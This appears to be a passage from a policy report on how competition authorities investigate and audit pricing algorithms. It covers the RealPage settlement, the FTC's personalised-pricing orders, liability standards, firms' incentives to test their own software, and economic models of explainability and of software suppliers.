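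The purpose of the investigation also affects what the authority can use. In Germany, firms have stronger rights of defence when an authority wants to fine them than when it only wants to stop the conduct. In fine proceedings, they do not have to help with their own prosecution, and searches require a judge's warrant. A fine may also depend on whether someone acted intentionally or negligently, so the authority needs to know who understood the algorithm's behaviour and since when.

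Authorities can penalise people and companies that mislead them. According to Morrison Foerster, the CMA recently imposed its first civil penalties on individuals for concealing evidence during an inspection, and the European Commission fined the building-materials company Kingspan for giving misleading information in a merger review. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also goes beyond requests for existing documents by letting the CMA require the large technology firms it has designated to carry out a test or demonstration that it specifies.

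### Why the objective matters more in a black box

If people can follow the algorithm, the authority can isolate the relevant code, such as the lines that use a rival's price. If it is a black box, the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt expect to focus on the objective the programmers set and on the relationship between inputs and outputs. The objective is usually in the code even when the pricing rule is not, and the authority can observe inputs and prices without understanding the steps between them.

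The two authorities give the objective a much smaller role than Crane's similar-sounding argument does. They list it as one of many facts that might be direct or circumstantial evidence, along with how the algorithm reacts to competitors' prices, any communication through it, and its similarity to competitors' algorithms.

The easiest way to study inputs and outputs is to compare past inputs with the prices that followed, using statistical methods that authorities' economists already know. The two authorities warn that simple methods may fail on complex algorithms. They can fail even on the punishing rule in the two-price market, under which the bookseller charges the low price after a week in which exactly one firm did. If the records contain all four combinations of last week's prices equally often, the bookseller charges the high price half the time, whether the rival's last price was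 high or low. A regression that considers each firm's last price separately would therefore find no reaction to the rival, although the rule depends entirely on whether the two prices matched. The economist would have to include the combination of the two prices in the regression, or test the program in a sandbox.

The European Commission reportedly analysed 5.2 terabytes of actual results from about 1.7 billion searches in its 2017 Google Shopping case, which concerned the ranking of search results.

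### Cases that authorities settled without the code

In 2016 the CMA found that two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA proved the agreement mainly with the sellers' emails. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt report that the CMA took the algorithm into account only when it calculated the penalty.

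A French decision of 2006 concerned construction firms around Paris that had rigged bids for public works. Software had generated the price lists for their "cover bids", which firms submit in order to lose. Investigators could prove this from the documents they seized, so they did not need to examine the algorithm in detail.

In 2018, the Bundeskartellamt examined whether software or people had raised air fares after the airline Air Berlin became insolvent. It found that the airlines had set the parameters for price adjustments separately for each flight, actively managed changes to them, and entered unexpected events by hand. This finding did not affect the authority's decision not to open proceedings, which it made partly because the increases had not lasted long and the loss of Air Berlin's seats would have raised fares in a competitive market too. Its published findings concern how people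 used the software, and an official who had read only the code would have missed the parameters they chose.

Code can also show that a restriction exists without showing that companies agreed to it. The European Court of Justice's 2016 Eturas judgment concerned a Lithuanian booking system that limited the discounts competing travel agencies could offer online. Anyone who read the program could have found the limit, but the legal question was whether the agencies knew about it, which depended on whether they had read a message from the system's administrator.

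### RealPage: limits on data and design

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the proposed settlement, summarises the allegations that RealPage and the landlords agreed to share sensitive information and to use software that aligned their pricing, and that RealPage monopolised or tried to monopolise the market for such software. The department cites RealPage's and the landlords' use of the saying about a rising tide lifting all ships as evidence that the alignment was deliberate.

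The settlement bars almost all use of competing landlords' nonpublic data in recommending rents and limits the use of that data in training. RealPage may train its models on the data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from leases still in effect. The company may not train its current models to recognise price differences between areas smaller than a state. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) also requires RealPage to retrain models that do not meet these limits. Retraining is necessary because deleting the data would not remove its influence from the parameters a model has already learned.

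The proposed judgment also changes several features of the software:

| Feature | How it works or allegedly worked | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Price range based on competitors' rents | Recommendations could go above the range but not below it | Recommendations may go as far below the range as above it |
| Limit on daily changes | Restricts how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's | The limits on increases and decreases must be equal, and the landlord sets them |
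| Sold-out rule | Raises the recommended rent once enough apartments of one type are let | The rule may use only the property's own information |
| Target number of leases | A lower target can raise the recommended rent | RealPage may not lower the target, except by rounding |
| Automatic acceptance | Applies recommended rents without separate approval | Each landlord must set its own limits |

Suppose competitors' rents range from $1,800 to $2,200, and the software can recommend up to 10 percent more than the top of that range. Previously, it could recommend rents from $1,800 to $2,420. Under the proposed judgment, it could also go 10 percent below the bottom, to $1,620, and competitors' nonpublic rents could no longer determine the range. A one-sided limit like the earlier one would not appear in a formula for a landlord's revenue, but an auditor could find it by reading the code.

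The Justice Department does not say in its statement whether it learned about these features from code, documents or witnesses. RealPage settled without a trial or an admission, so no court had to decide what the code proved.

Code has a clearer role in checking whether RealPage complies. A monitor would report to the department every year for three years, and the department could extend the term by up to 18 months. Both could inspect the code and pseudocode for what the department calls "independent verification", and could obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models and how the software sets rents. Kroll and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which a developer commits to specific properties and an outsider checks them. The monitor would only have to check whether the software uses forbidden data or contains a forbidden feature, not discover RealPage's aim.

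The Justice Department would also require RealPage's compliance officer to audit the restricted features regularly. The company's general counsel would have to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that RealPage had followed the rules on data and design.

### Later cases in 2026

The states have continued their own litigation. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), which the states filed in June, settles Sherman Act and state-law claims against LivCor, one of the landlords. According to Morrison Foerster, the Justice Department reached a proposed decree with another large landlord in the third quarter, and a federal court allowed a group of states to pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords. The District of Columbia obtained further settlements in a parallel case. Such settlements can change how landlords use the software, but they don't show how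 a court would have judged its code.

A lawsuit over pricing software can go forward without evidence from the code. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a private lawsuit about hotels in Atlantic City that a lower court had dismissed. The plaintiffs alleged that competing hotels gave current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures to a shared pricing platform, knew that the others did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The appeals court found these allegations sufficient for the case to continue, though the plaintiffs still have to prove them. Because the allegations concern what data the hotels shared and how they acted, the plaintiffs could make them without knowing what the platform's software was built to maximise.

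Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, gave companies similar advice in September, saying they should know what data go into a pricing tool, where its outputs go, and whether it pools competitors' nonpublic information. He added that engineers, salespeople, suppliers and executives may each know only part of how a pricing arrangement works. More people can therefore report it. The department offers leniency to companies that come forward and rewards to whistleblowers, and a report from an engineer could save it months of reading code.

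### The FTC's orders on personalised pricing

To study prices that vary from one customer to the next, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a different power, Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing*, 2026). On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they use personal data to set prices (Durbin, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*, 2026). It also asked about the pay of drivers and delivery workers. The FTC has not accused any of the nine companies of breaking the law.

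*FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the ride-sharing and delivery companies must document the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use to set or adjust prices and pay. A company could describe all of these without handing over source code. Each company has 45 days to respond after receiving its order, so the replies are not due until about mid-December.

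JetBlue said that it does not use personal information or browsing history to set individual fares, and Delta said that it has never used or tested individual offers based on personal data. An auditor can check these denials more easily than a claim about a system's aim, because a pricing program that receives no information about the customer cannot charge one customer more than another on that basis. The auditor would still have to look for indirect information, such as a customer's location or type of phone.

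Outsiders can sometimes detect such differences from prices alone. Chen describes a December 2025 report on Instacart's pricing experiments, in which different customers saw different prices for identical groceries. Consumer groups had uncovered the experiments without any legal power to demand information. The report led to an FTC investigation, and Instacart stopped the experiments.

The FTC may also require companies to tell customers that they use personal data to set prices. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to FTC Ferguson 9.9.2026* (2026) summarises a policy that the agency proposed in August. Under this policy, a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if customers reasonably expect that a price does not depend on their personal data and the company does not clearly disclose that it does. An authority could enforce this policy by comparing the software's inputs with what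 the company told its customers.

### Obstacles to obtaining the code

Firms often object that their code is a trade secret. The RealPage settlement addresses this by limiting who can see the code. The Justice Department could inspect it at a place of the department's choosing, with confidentiality safeguards, and generally could not share it outside the executive branch except in legal proceedings. If RealPage had marked material as confidential, the department would have to give the company ten days' notice before disclosing it in most proceedings. The monitor's access is "subject to reasonable protection for trade secrets", which could still lead to disputes over what is reasonable. These terms suggest that trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold code from the public than from an authority.

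A lack of expertise is harder to solve, because someone still has to understand the code. Under the settlement, the monitor could hire consultants and RealPage would have to pay them. An authority that is still investigating usually can't do this and needs its own specialists. In 2019, the French and German authorities recommended that authorities keep expanding their expertise through discussions with businesses, academics and other regulators.

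Sometimes the firm no longer has the version that set the disputed prices. The bookseller, for example, may have overwritten its learned parameters every night. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt mention a proposal by a British expert panel led by the economist Jason Furman to require companies to keep an auditable record of how they develop and use algorithms. For a self-learning system, this record would have to include the parameters and inputs as well as the code. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues propose could show that the firm had not altered the record later, but they would not help if it had kept no record.

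The supplier may also be in another country, where the authority cannot easily search its offices or enforce a request. The French and German authorities list the software's developer, the company that hosts it and the firm that uses it as possible sources of information. If the bookseller rents its software from a foreign supplier, a local authority can still demand the contract, the settings, and a log of the data the bookseller sent and the prices it received. It could also ask the bookseller to submit test inputs through its own account. This would give the authority evidence about the pricing rule, but not the supplier's objective function or training data.

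### Should firms have to use simple algorithms?

An authority could avoid many of these problems by allowing only software that it can read. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, the economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess examine when this would be worthwhile. In their model, a regulator can learn only a limited amount about a complex algorithm, and the regulator and the firm using it have different goals. The regulator decides whether to allow complex algorithms and, if so, which of their properties to check.

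The economists find that restricting firms to fully transparent algorithms is inefficient if the firm's interests don't differ too much from the regulator's and complex algorithms perform sufficiently better than simple ones. Suppose a readable program would bring the bookseller and its customers a combined benefit of $100,000 a year, while a neural network would bring them $120,000 because it predicts demand better. If the bookseller could use the network to set prices that do $30,000 of harm without the regulator noticing, the readable program would be better. If a check reduced that harm to $10,000, the regulator should allow the network.

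Blattner, Nelson and Spiess find that checking an algorithm's average behaviour is generally inefficient, and that a regulator does better by targeting the source of the conflict between its interests and the firm's. When they applied this to consumer lending, complex models with targeted checks were better for both the lender and the regulator than simple, transparent models. For pricing, a targeted check would examine how the program responds when a rival undercuts it, rather than what it charges in an average week.

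Their first condition holds less clearly for pricing, where the conflict may be large because sellers generally want higher prices and customers want lower ones. The model also concerns one firm's algorithm, while the harm from collusion depends on how several firms' algorithms respond to each other. A ban on complex software would not prevent collusion by itself, since a few lines of readable code are enough for a punishment scheme, but an auditor could find the scheme in such code.

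### Chen's case for regulating data and design

Chen thinks legal scholars have focused too much on whether algorithms collude as people do. In her view, pricing algorithms can weaken competition in ways that hardly resemble collusion, and their behaviour depends on features that regulators can control directly. She accepts that inspecting source code is usually effective for auditing simple algorithms. For pricing systems more generally, she emphasises three features.

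The first feature is commitment, because software can follow the same strategy for a long time. For example, even without an agreement, a rival has little reason to cut its prices if it knows the bookseller's program will always match the cuts. The second feature is the data the system receives, and the third is the role of outside suppliers and platforms, which have their own interests and may serve many competitors at once.

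Chen therefore argues for restrictions on the use of data and for rules on design and transparency, alongside antitrust law. The RealPage settlement applies similar ideas to one company. General rules could cover other suppliers without a separate lawsuit against each, and authorities would not have to prove an agreement first.

Such rules are also easier to audit than a system's aim. An auditor can trace whether a competitor's nonpublic rents enter a model, or test whether a limit treats increases and decreases alike. Neither result depends on the manager's intent or the objective function. But the authority has to know in advance which data and features are harmful, and a restriction that suits rented housing may not suit books. The Justice Department describes the RealPage limits as specific to the facts of that industry.

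Restrictions on competitors' nonpublic data would also leave a large gap. The Q-learning programs in the 2020 simulations reached high prices using only both firms' past prices and their own profits. If two booksellers used similar programs, each could track the prices on the other's website and comply with all of these restrictions.

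## Why developers check what their systems pursue, and why they may not

Authorities would have less software to inspect if firms reliably inspected their own. If an objective function is as easy to read as Crane believes, the developer and the firm that uses the system can read it before any official does. They also have their own reasons to check whether the system pursues that objective.

### What a firm gains by checking

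A system with the wrong objective usually costs its owner money. The network that learned to charge a dollar less than the rival sold the novel at a loss during the rival's clearance sale, and the formula that left out returns cost the shop $110 a week. A manager who could find either mistake with a day's testing would do so without an order from an authority. Developers of AI models already pay for audits that look for hidden objectives.

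Customers may also want assurance. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) argues that people are less likely to use a company's AI if they do not trust it. This is probably a weaker reason to check pricing software, because shoppers see a novel's price but not the software that set it. A bookseller choosing a supplier of pricing software has more reason to ask for assurance, since it could have to pay for the supplier's mistakes.

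### Two standards of liability

How much a firm gains from checking also depends on when the law holds it responsible for collusion by its software. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt describe two standards that legal scholars have proposed.

Under a foreseeability standard, a firm is liable if it could have foreseen the collusion and failed to take reasonable care. A court would examine the program's code, safeguards, reward structure and range of tasks. Supporters argue that holding firms liable for behaviour no expert could have predicted might discourage them from using particular algorithms. The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke have considered a narrower version, in which a firm is liable only if it became aware of coordinated behaviour and failed to intervene.

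The other standard treats software like an employee. The European Court of Justice held in 1983 that a firm can be liable for the acts of a person authorised to act for it, even if its principal managers didn't know about those acts. The authorisation doesn't have to cover breaking the law. By analogy, a bookseller that lets software set its prices would be liable for the software's collusion, whether the pricing rule was three readable lines or a neural network. The two authorities note that this standard would apply the same rules to people and programs and encourage firms to take precautions, but they don't choose between the two standards.

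Suppose the bookseller thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its software will learn to collude, which would bring a $500,000 fine. A $20,000 test would reveal the problem in time to fix it. Under the employee standard, the test removes an expected fine of $50,000, so it is worth running. Under the foreseeability standard, the incentive is just as strong if the court asks what a careful firm would have found. But if liability depends on what the managers actually knew, as in the narrower version, the firm can avoid the fine by not testing.

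The employee standard also loses much of its effect if authorities rarely detect collusion. If they catch one case in four, the expected fine is $12,500, less than the test costs.

British consumer law already closely resembles the employee standard. The CMA tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed it. Competition law is more difficult because the authority usually has to prove an agreement as well. American courts hold companies criminally responsible for their employees' antitrust violations even when the employees ignored company policy. But Harrington argues that someone or something at the firm must still have taken part in a meeting of minds.

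In Harrington's example, the managers did not. He explains why the software may not have either with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Programs might likewise coordinate prices without understanding that they are doing so, though Harrington acknowledges that Searle has critics. The employee standard could therefore make the firm responsible for its software's conduct without settling whether that conduct was an agreement.

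### How a firm can check its own software

The bookseller's manager could start by writing down that the software should maximise profit after returns, without selling below cost or using the rival's nonpublic data. The developer could then run the software on data from past weeks and from invented ones, including one in which the rival holds a clearance sale. The CMA recommends similar trials for AI agents that deal with consumers, including A/B tests, which compare two versions, and unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. After the launch, an experienced person should regularly check that the agent behaves as intended and quickly correct its prompts or procedures if it doesn't.

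Harrington suggests that firms also build a test into the software. If the law prohibited pricing rules with certain properties, a learning system could periodically test its current rule for those properties. Where feasible, the developer could also prevent the system from adopting a prohibited rule.

The bookseller's software might copy its pricing rule every Sunday night and run the copy against a simulated rival that cuts its price for one week. If the copy kept its price low after the rival's price had recovered, the software would alert the manager. Once someone has written such a test, repeating it takes very little work, and it can catch a rule the system learned long after the launch.

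The test needs a clear definition of illegal pricing rules, which current law does not provide. Harrington points out that managers cannot avoid illegal conduct if they don't know what it is. They also have less reason to comply if they expect courts to judge algorithms inaccurately, because a conviction would then depend less on what their software had done. For now, a firm has to decide for itself which responses to a rival look suspicious.

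### What officials tell firms to do

Officials expect firms to know how their pricing tools work. The CMA's *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024) warns that "not knowing what an algorithm is doing is no excuse", and applies this to suppliers as well as users. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) adds that firms may need to audit the input data and statistical methods of both their own software and third-party software.

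For language models, the CMA suggests testing how prompt wording affects the results and adding an explicit ban on collusion to the prompt. Testing the wording makes sense, since Fish and colleagues found that two ordinary-looking instructions led to quite different prices. The ban is less promising. Telling models not to collude did not reduce collusion in the test described in *Institutional AI*, so a firm that adds a ban still needs to watch the prices its model sets.

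In November 2024, the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division added questions about AI to its guidance on compliance programmes, including whether a company assesses the antitrust risks of new tools and involves its compliance staff in deploying them. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad urged companies to answer these questions before a grand jury subpoena forces them to. He warned that some companies review AI for privacy, security and bias without checking whether it helps competitors coordinate. A lawyer's approval would not protect these companies, because prosecutors have to prove only that the conduct was intentional, not that the defendant knew it was a crime.

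Both countries also pay informants. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones. It now also offers leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. In January 2026, the Antitrust Division announced its first whistleblower reward, $1 million for information about bid rigging in online used-vehicle auctions. An engineer who finds a worrying test result may therefore report it before the employer does. That makes detection more likely, but it also gives an employer who fears being reported a reason not to order the test.

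Most of this advice concerns shared software and confidential data, which a firm can check by tracing what goes into its pricing tool. It is much less help to a bookseller whose own software has learned to keep prices high from public information alone. The CMA says this could happen but does not say that the firm would be liable. Criminal liability is even less certain. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*, courts have not tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 case ended in a plea deal, and the Justice Department considered criminal charges over algorithmic pricing by housing managers before choosing civil ones.

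### When collusion looks like success

A firm that checks its software usually wants to know whether the software does what the firm wants. In Harrington's story of two booksellers whose self-learning systems gradually raise prices, both managers review the results, are delighted and keep the software. They have confirmed that it pursues profit, but the firms are now colluding in the economic sense.

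Such reviews could even make collusion more likely without the managers knowing it. If each bookseller tries several programs and keeps the most profitable, it will tend to drop those that start price wars and keep those that settle at high prices with the rival's program.

Checking profits can still lead a firm to correct some high prices, but it works better against failed learning than against collusion. In the simulations by Asker and colleagues, the programs that got stuck could have earned about twice as much by undercutting the rival. A firm that discovered this would have good reason to cut its price. But if the rival's software punishes undercutting, the firm may find that the high price is the most profitable one.

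The bookseller might leave its software alone even if the test were free. Suppose collusion would earn it an extra $150,000, and authorities would detect the collusion and impose the $500,000 fine in one case out of four. The expected fine is $125,000, which is less than the gain, so a bookseller that cared only about money would not change the software.

### When it pays not to know

According to Glad, intent depends on "what you knew and what you did with what you knew". Managers who knowingly rely on a colluding system would meet that standard, but it is less clear that managers who never checked the system would. Harrington reads the Sherman Act to mean that managers who did not foresee the collusion have not agreed to it. Testing the system before launch could remove that defence.

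A firm that tests its software and finds no signs of collusion can use the report to show that it took care. But if it finds such signs and keeps the software anyway, the report becomes evidence of intent or negligence, which may affect the fine. A firm that expects a test to find signs of collusion may therefore prefer to have no report.

European law may offer a way to weaken this incentive. In Eturas, the case about the booking system that limited travel agencies' discounts, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to presume that the agencies knew of the administrator's message if other objective and consistent evidence supported this. An agency could rebut the presumption, for example by proving that it had not received the message. An agency that knew could still avoid liability by publicly distancing itself from the limit, reporting it, or systematically giving larger discounts.

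A similar presumption for pricing software could treat a firm as knowing what it would have learned from its own logs and a routine test. Not checking would then protect the firm much less. The presumption would have to be rebuttable, since even a careful test can miss a rare response.

### How audits can make software harder to understand

Firms can also choose how easy their software is to understand. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) examines how audits affect that choice. It defines explainability as the extent to which people can identify an algorithm's misconduct. In a 2019 McKinsey survey it cites, 39 percent of respondents recognised explainability as a risk, but only 21 percent said they were actively addressing it.

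Their model has one firm and one regulator. The firm chooses the algorithm's explainability, x, and the probability that it complies with the law, p, to make the following total as small as possible:

```
C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F
```

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would otherwise be. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find faults more easily. The rest is the expected fine, which is the chance of misconduct (1 − p) times the chance of an audit (m), the chance that an audit detects the misconduct (η), and the fine (F).

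Explainability helps a firm find faults in its program, but it may also help an auditor detect misconduct. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the chance of an audit is 20 percent. The bookseller's opaque network has a 30 percent chance of misconduct, which an audit would detect half the time, so the expected fine is $30,000. With a more explainable program, the bookseller could find some faults itself and reduce the chance of misconduct to 20 percent. If an audit would still detect misconduct half the time, the expected fine would fall to $20,000. But if an audit would detect it 90 percent of the time, the expected fine would rise to $36,000. The bookseller would then keep the opaque network unless the explainable program saved it more than $6,000 in other costs.

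If explainability doesn't affect the auditor's success, the threat of audits always leads the firm to invest in it. If explainability helps the auditor a great deal and the firm only a little, the firm makes its algorithm harder to understand than it would have been without audits. Lambin and Raizonville call this obfuscation. It is more likely when misconduct is very profitable, as collusion can be. If an audit could never detect misconduct in the original algorithm, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance, because it doesn't risk a fine.

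Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can encourage or discourage the use of explainable ones. A regulator may audit explainable programs less often because it assumes that firms that invest in explainability probably comply. If the chance of an audit fell to 10 percent for the bookseller's explainable program, the expected fine would be $18,000, and the program would become attractive. But a regulator might target explainable programs because it can audit them more successfully. If the chance of an audit were 40 percent, the expected fine would be $72,000.

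Disclosure always increases explainability and compliance if explainability doesn't affect audits. It can reduce both when the fine is small and explainability helps auditors a lot but hardly reduces the cost of compliance. For the worst cases, Lambin and Raizonville suggest a minimum standard of explainability or no audits at all. A minimum standard would require a way to measure explainability, which they acknowledge is a difficulty. They also suggest that lawmakers could change regulators' objectives to stop them from targeting explainable programs.

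The model assumes that the firm already uses an algorithm and earns a fixed revenue, and that all checks take place before the algorithm is used on a large scale. It also assumes that the regulator has to prove misconduct, never fines an innocent firm, ignores the firm's profits, and cannot commit in advance to an audit rate. Lambin and Raizonville note that firms would have a much stronger incentive to make their algorithms explainable if they had to prove their innocence. The model leaves out rivals, so it does not show how two firms' choices would affect each other.

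The model includes no data on how often audits backfire, but it suggests that an authority should avoid relying on explainability. In dynamic testing, an auditor runs the program on chosen inputs and can detect some misconduct without understanding the code, so the firm gains less by hiding how the program works. The model is therefore a stronger argument against audits that depend on reading code than against dynamic testing.

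### Whose profit a supplier's software serves

A bookseller that rents its pricing software may be unable to see the code, the learned parameters or the settings that competitors use. The supplier can see them, but Harrington (2024) points out in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* that a supplier designs a pricing algorithm to profit from selling it, rather than from using it as a firm that designs its own would.

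Harrington shows why a supplier with many competing customers may not profit from raising all their prices if they decide independently whether to buy from it. Suppose many bookshops each buy the novel for $6. A shop's weekly sales are on average 24 copies, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of the other shops' average price. When the shops compete, each charges $12, sells 12 copies and earns $72.

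If the software made every other shop charge the monopoly price of $15, a shop that also used it would earn $81, while one that did not could charge $12.75 and earn about $91. A shop would therefore have no reason to pay for software that raises its price. The supplier does better by leaving the average price at $12 and instead selling the ability to adjust prices as demand changes.

The calculation changes if the shops agree to adopt the software together. Each then compares the $81 it would earn if everyone adopted with the $72 it would earn if no one did. The supplier can charge more for software that works like a cartel manager. In this example, Harrington's formulas give the following average prices:

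| Share of shops using the software | Users' price if they adopt independently | Users' price if they adopt by agreement | Other shops' price under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $12.00 | $12.44 | $12.03 |
| 50 percent | $12.00 | $13.02 | $12.15 |
| 75 percent | $12.00 | $13.84 | $12.37 |
| 100 percent | $12.00 | $15.00 | – |

Although the software's prices average $12, as competing firms' prices would, the supplier makes them respond to demand as strongly as a cartel would, even without an agreement. If every shop used the software, an increase in demand of three copies per shop would raise the price by $1.50, compared with $1 if each shop had designed its own.

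### Testing for an agreement without the code

Harrington bases a test on this difference. An authority checks whether the average price charged by users of the software rises with the share of firms using it, either over time or between local markets. If it does, this is evidence that the users agreed to adopt the software. The authority doesn't need the objective function for this test, but it does need to know which firms adopted the software, what prices they charged, and what else may have affected those prices, such as costs.

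The results can be misleading if firms that adopt early differ from the rest. For example, if shops with high costs adopt first, the users' average price may start high and hide the effect of an agreement. The test doesn't work in a market with only two firms, because an agreement would have to include both and the share of users could not vary. It also fails if every firm has joined the agreement, including those that don't use the software.

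Researchers ran this test on German petrol stations and found that users of the software charged more when more stations had adopted it. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all had adopted it. This fits Harrington's prediction for an agreement, but self-learning software could perhaps produce the same pattern by keeping prices high whenever it faces a copy of itself. Harrington's model doesn't cover that process because it assumes any learning has already reached an equilibrium, an assumption he calls "admittedly heroic". He offers the test as a plus factor, to support other evidence of an agreement.

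The contract could provide some of that evidence. A supplier might offer a firm its software only if enough of the firm's competitors also sign up, or might charge each firm less as more join. An auditor who had only the code would miss both arrangements.

### Who answers for a supplier's software

In its 2016 VM Remonts judgment, the European Court of Justice set out three situations in which a firm can be liable for anticompetitive acts by an outside service provider:

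- The provider acted under the firm's direction or control.
- The firm knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them.
- The firm could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

A bookseller could include a clause in its contract that forbids the supplier to share the bookseller's data or use it for other customers. According to the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt, whether a breach of such a clause was foreseeable would depend on the case. The clause is easy to add and may help the bookseller's defence, but the bookseller still wouldn't know what the software does.

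The supplier may be liable too, because European law can hold a company responsible for helping a cartel even if it doesn't operate in the cartel's market. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* takes the CMA's investigation into the data supplier CoStar as a sign that platform providers may be liable for any anticompetitive effects they facilitate. Supplier liability could be particularly useful because a supplier can run its customers' programs together, which no single bookseller can do.

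### Checks that need a legal duty

A firm's willingness to check depends mainly on whether finding a fault would make it money or cost it money.

| What the check looks for | Firm's own incentive | Likely without a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing costs, such as returns | Mistakes reduce profit | Yes |
| Losses in unusual conditions | Mistakes reduce profit | Yes, if the firm thinks to test those conditions |
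| A lower price that would earn more now | The firm may gain customers and profit | Often |
| Competitors' confidential data among the inputs | The firm avoids fines and lawsuits, but may lose useful data | Mainly where the firm expects enforcement |
| Punishment of a rival's price cuts | The firm may have to give up profit, and the report may be used against it | Rarely |
| Higher prices when several customers' programs interact | The supplier may lose sales, and its customers cannot run the check | Rarely |

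A legal duty to test would add the most in the last two rows. It would need to specify the test and require firms to keep the results and the version of the software tested. It would also have to penalise firms that skip the test at least as heavily as those that run it and report a problem, or skipping it would still be cheaper.
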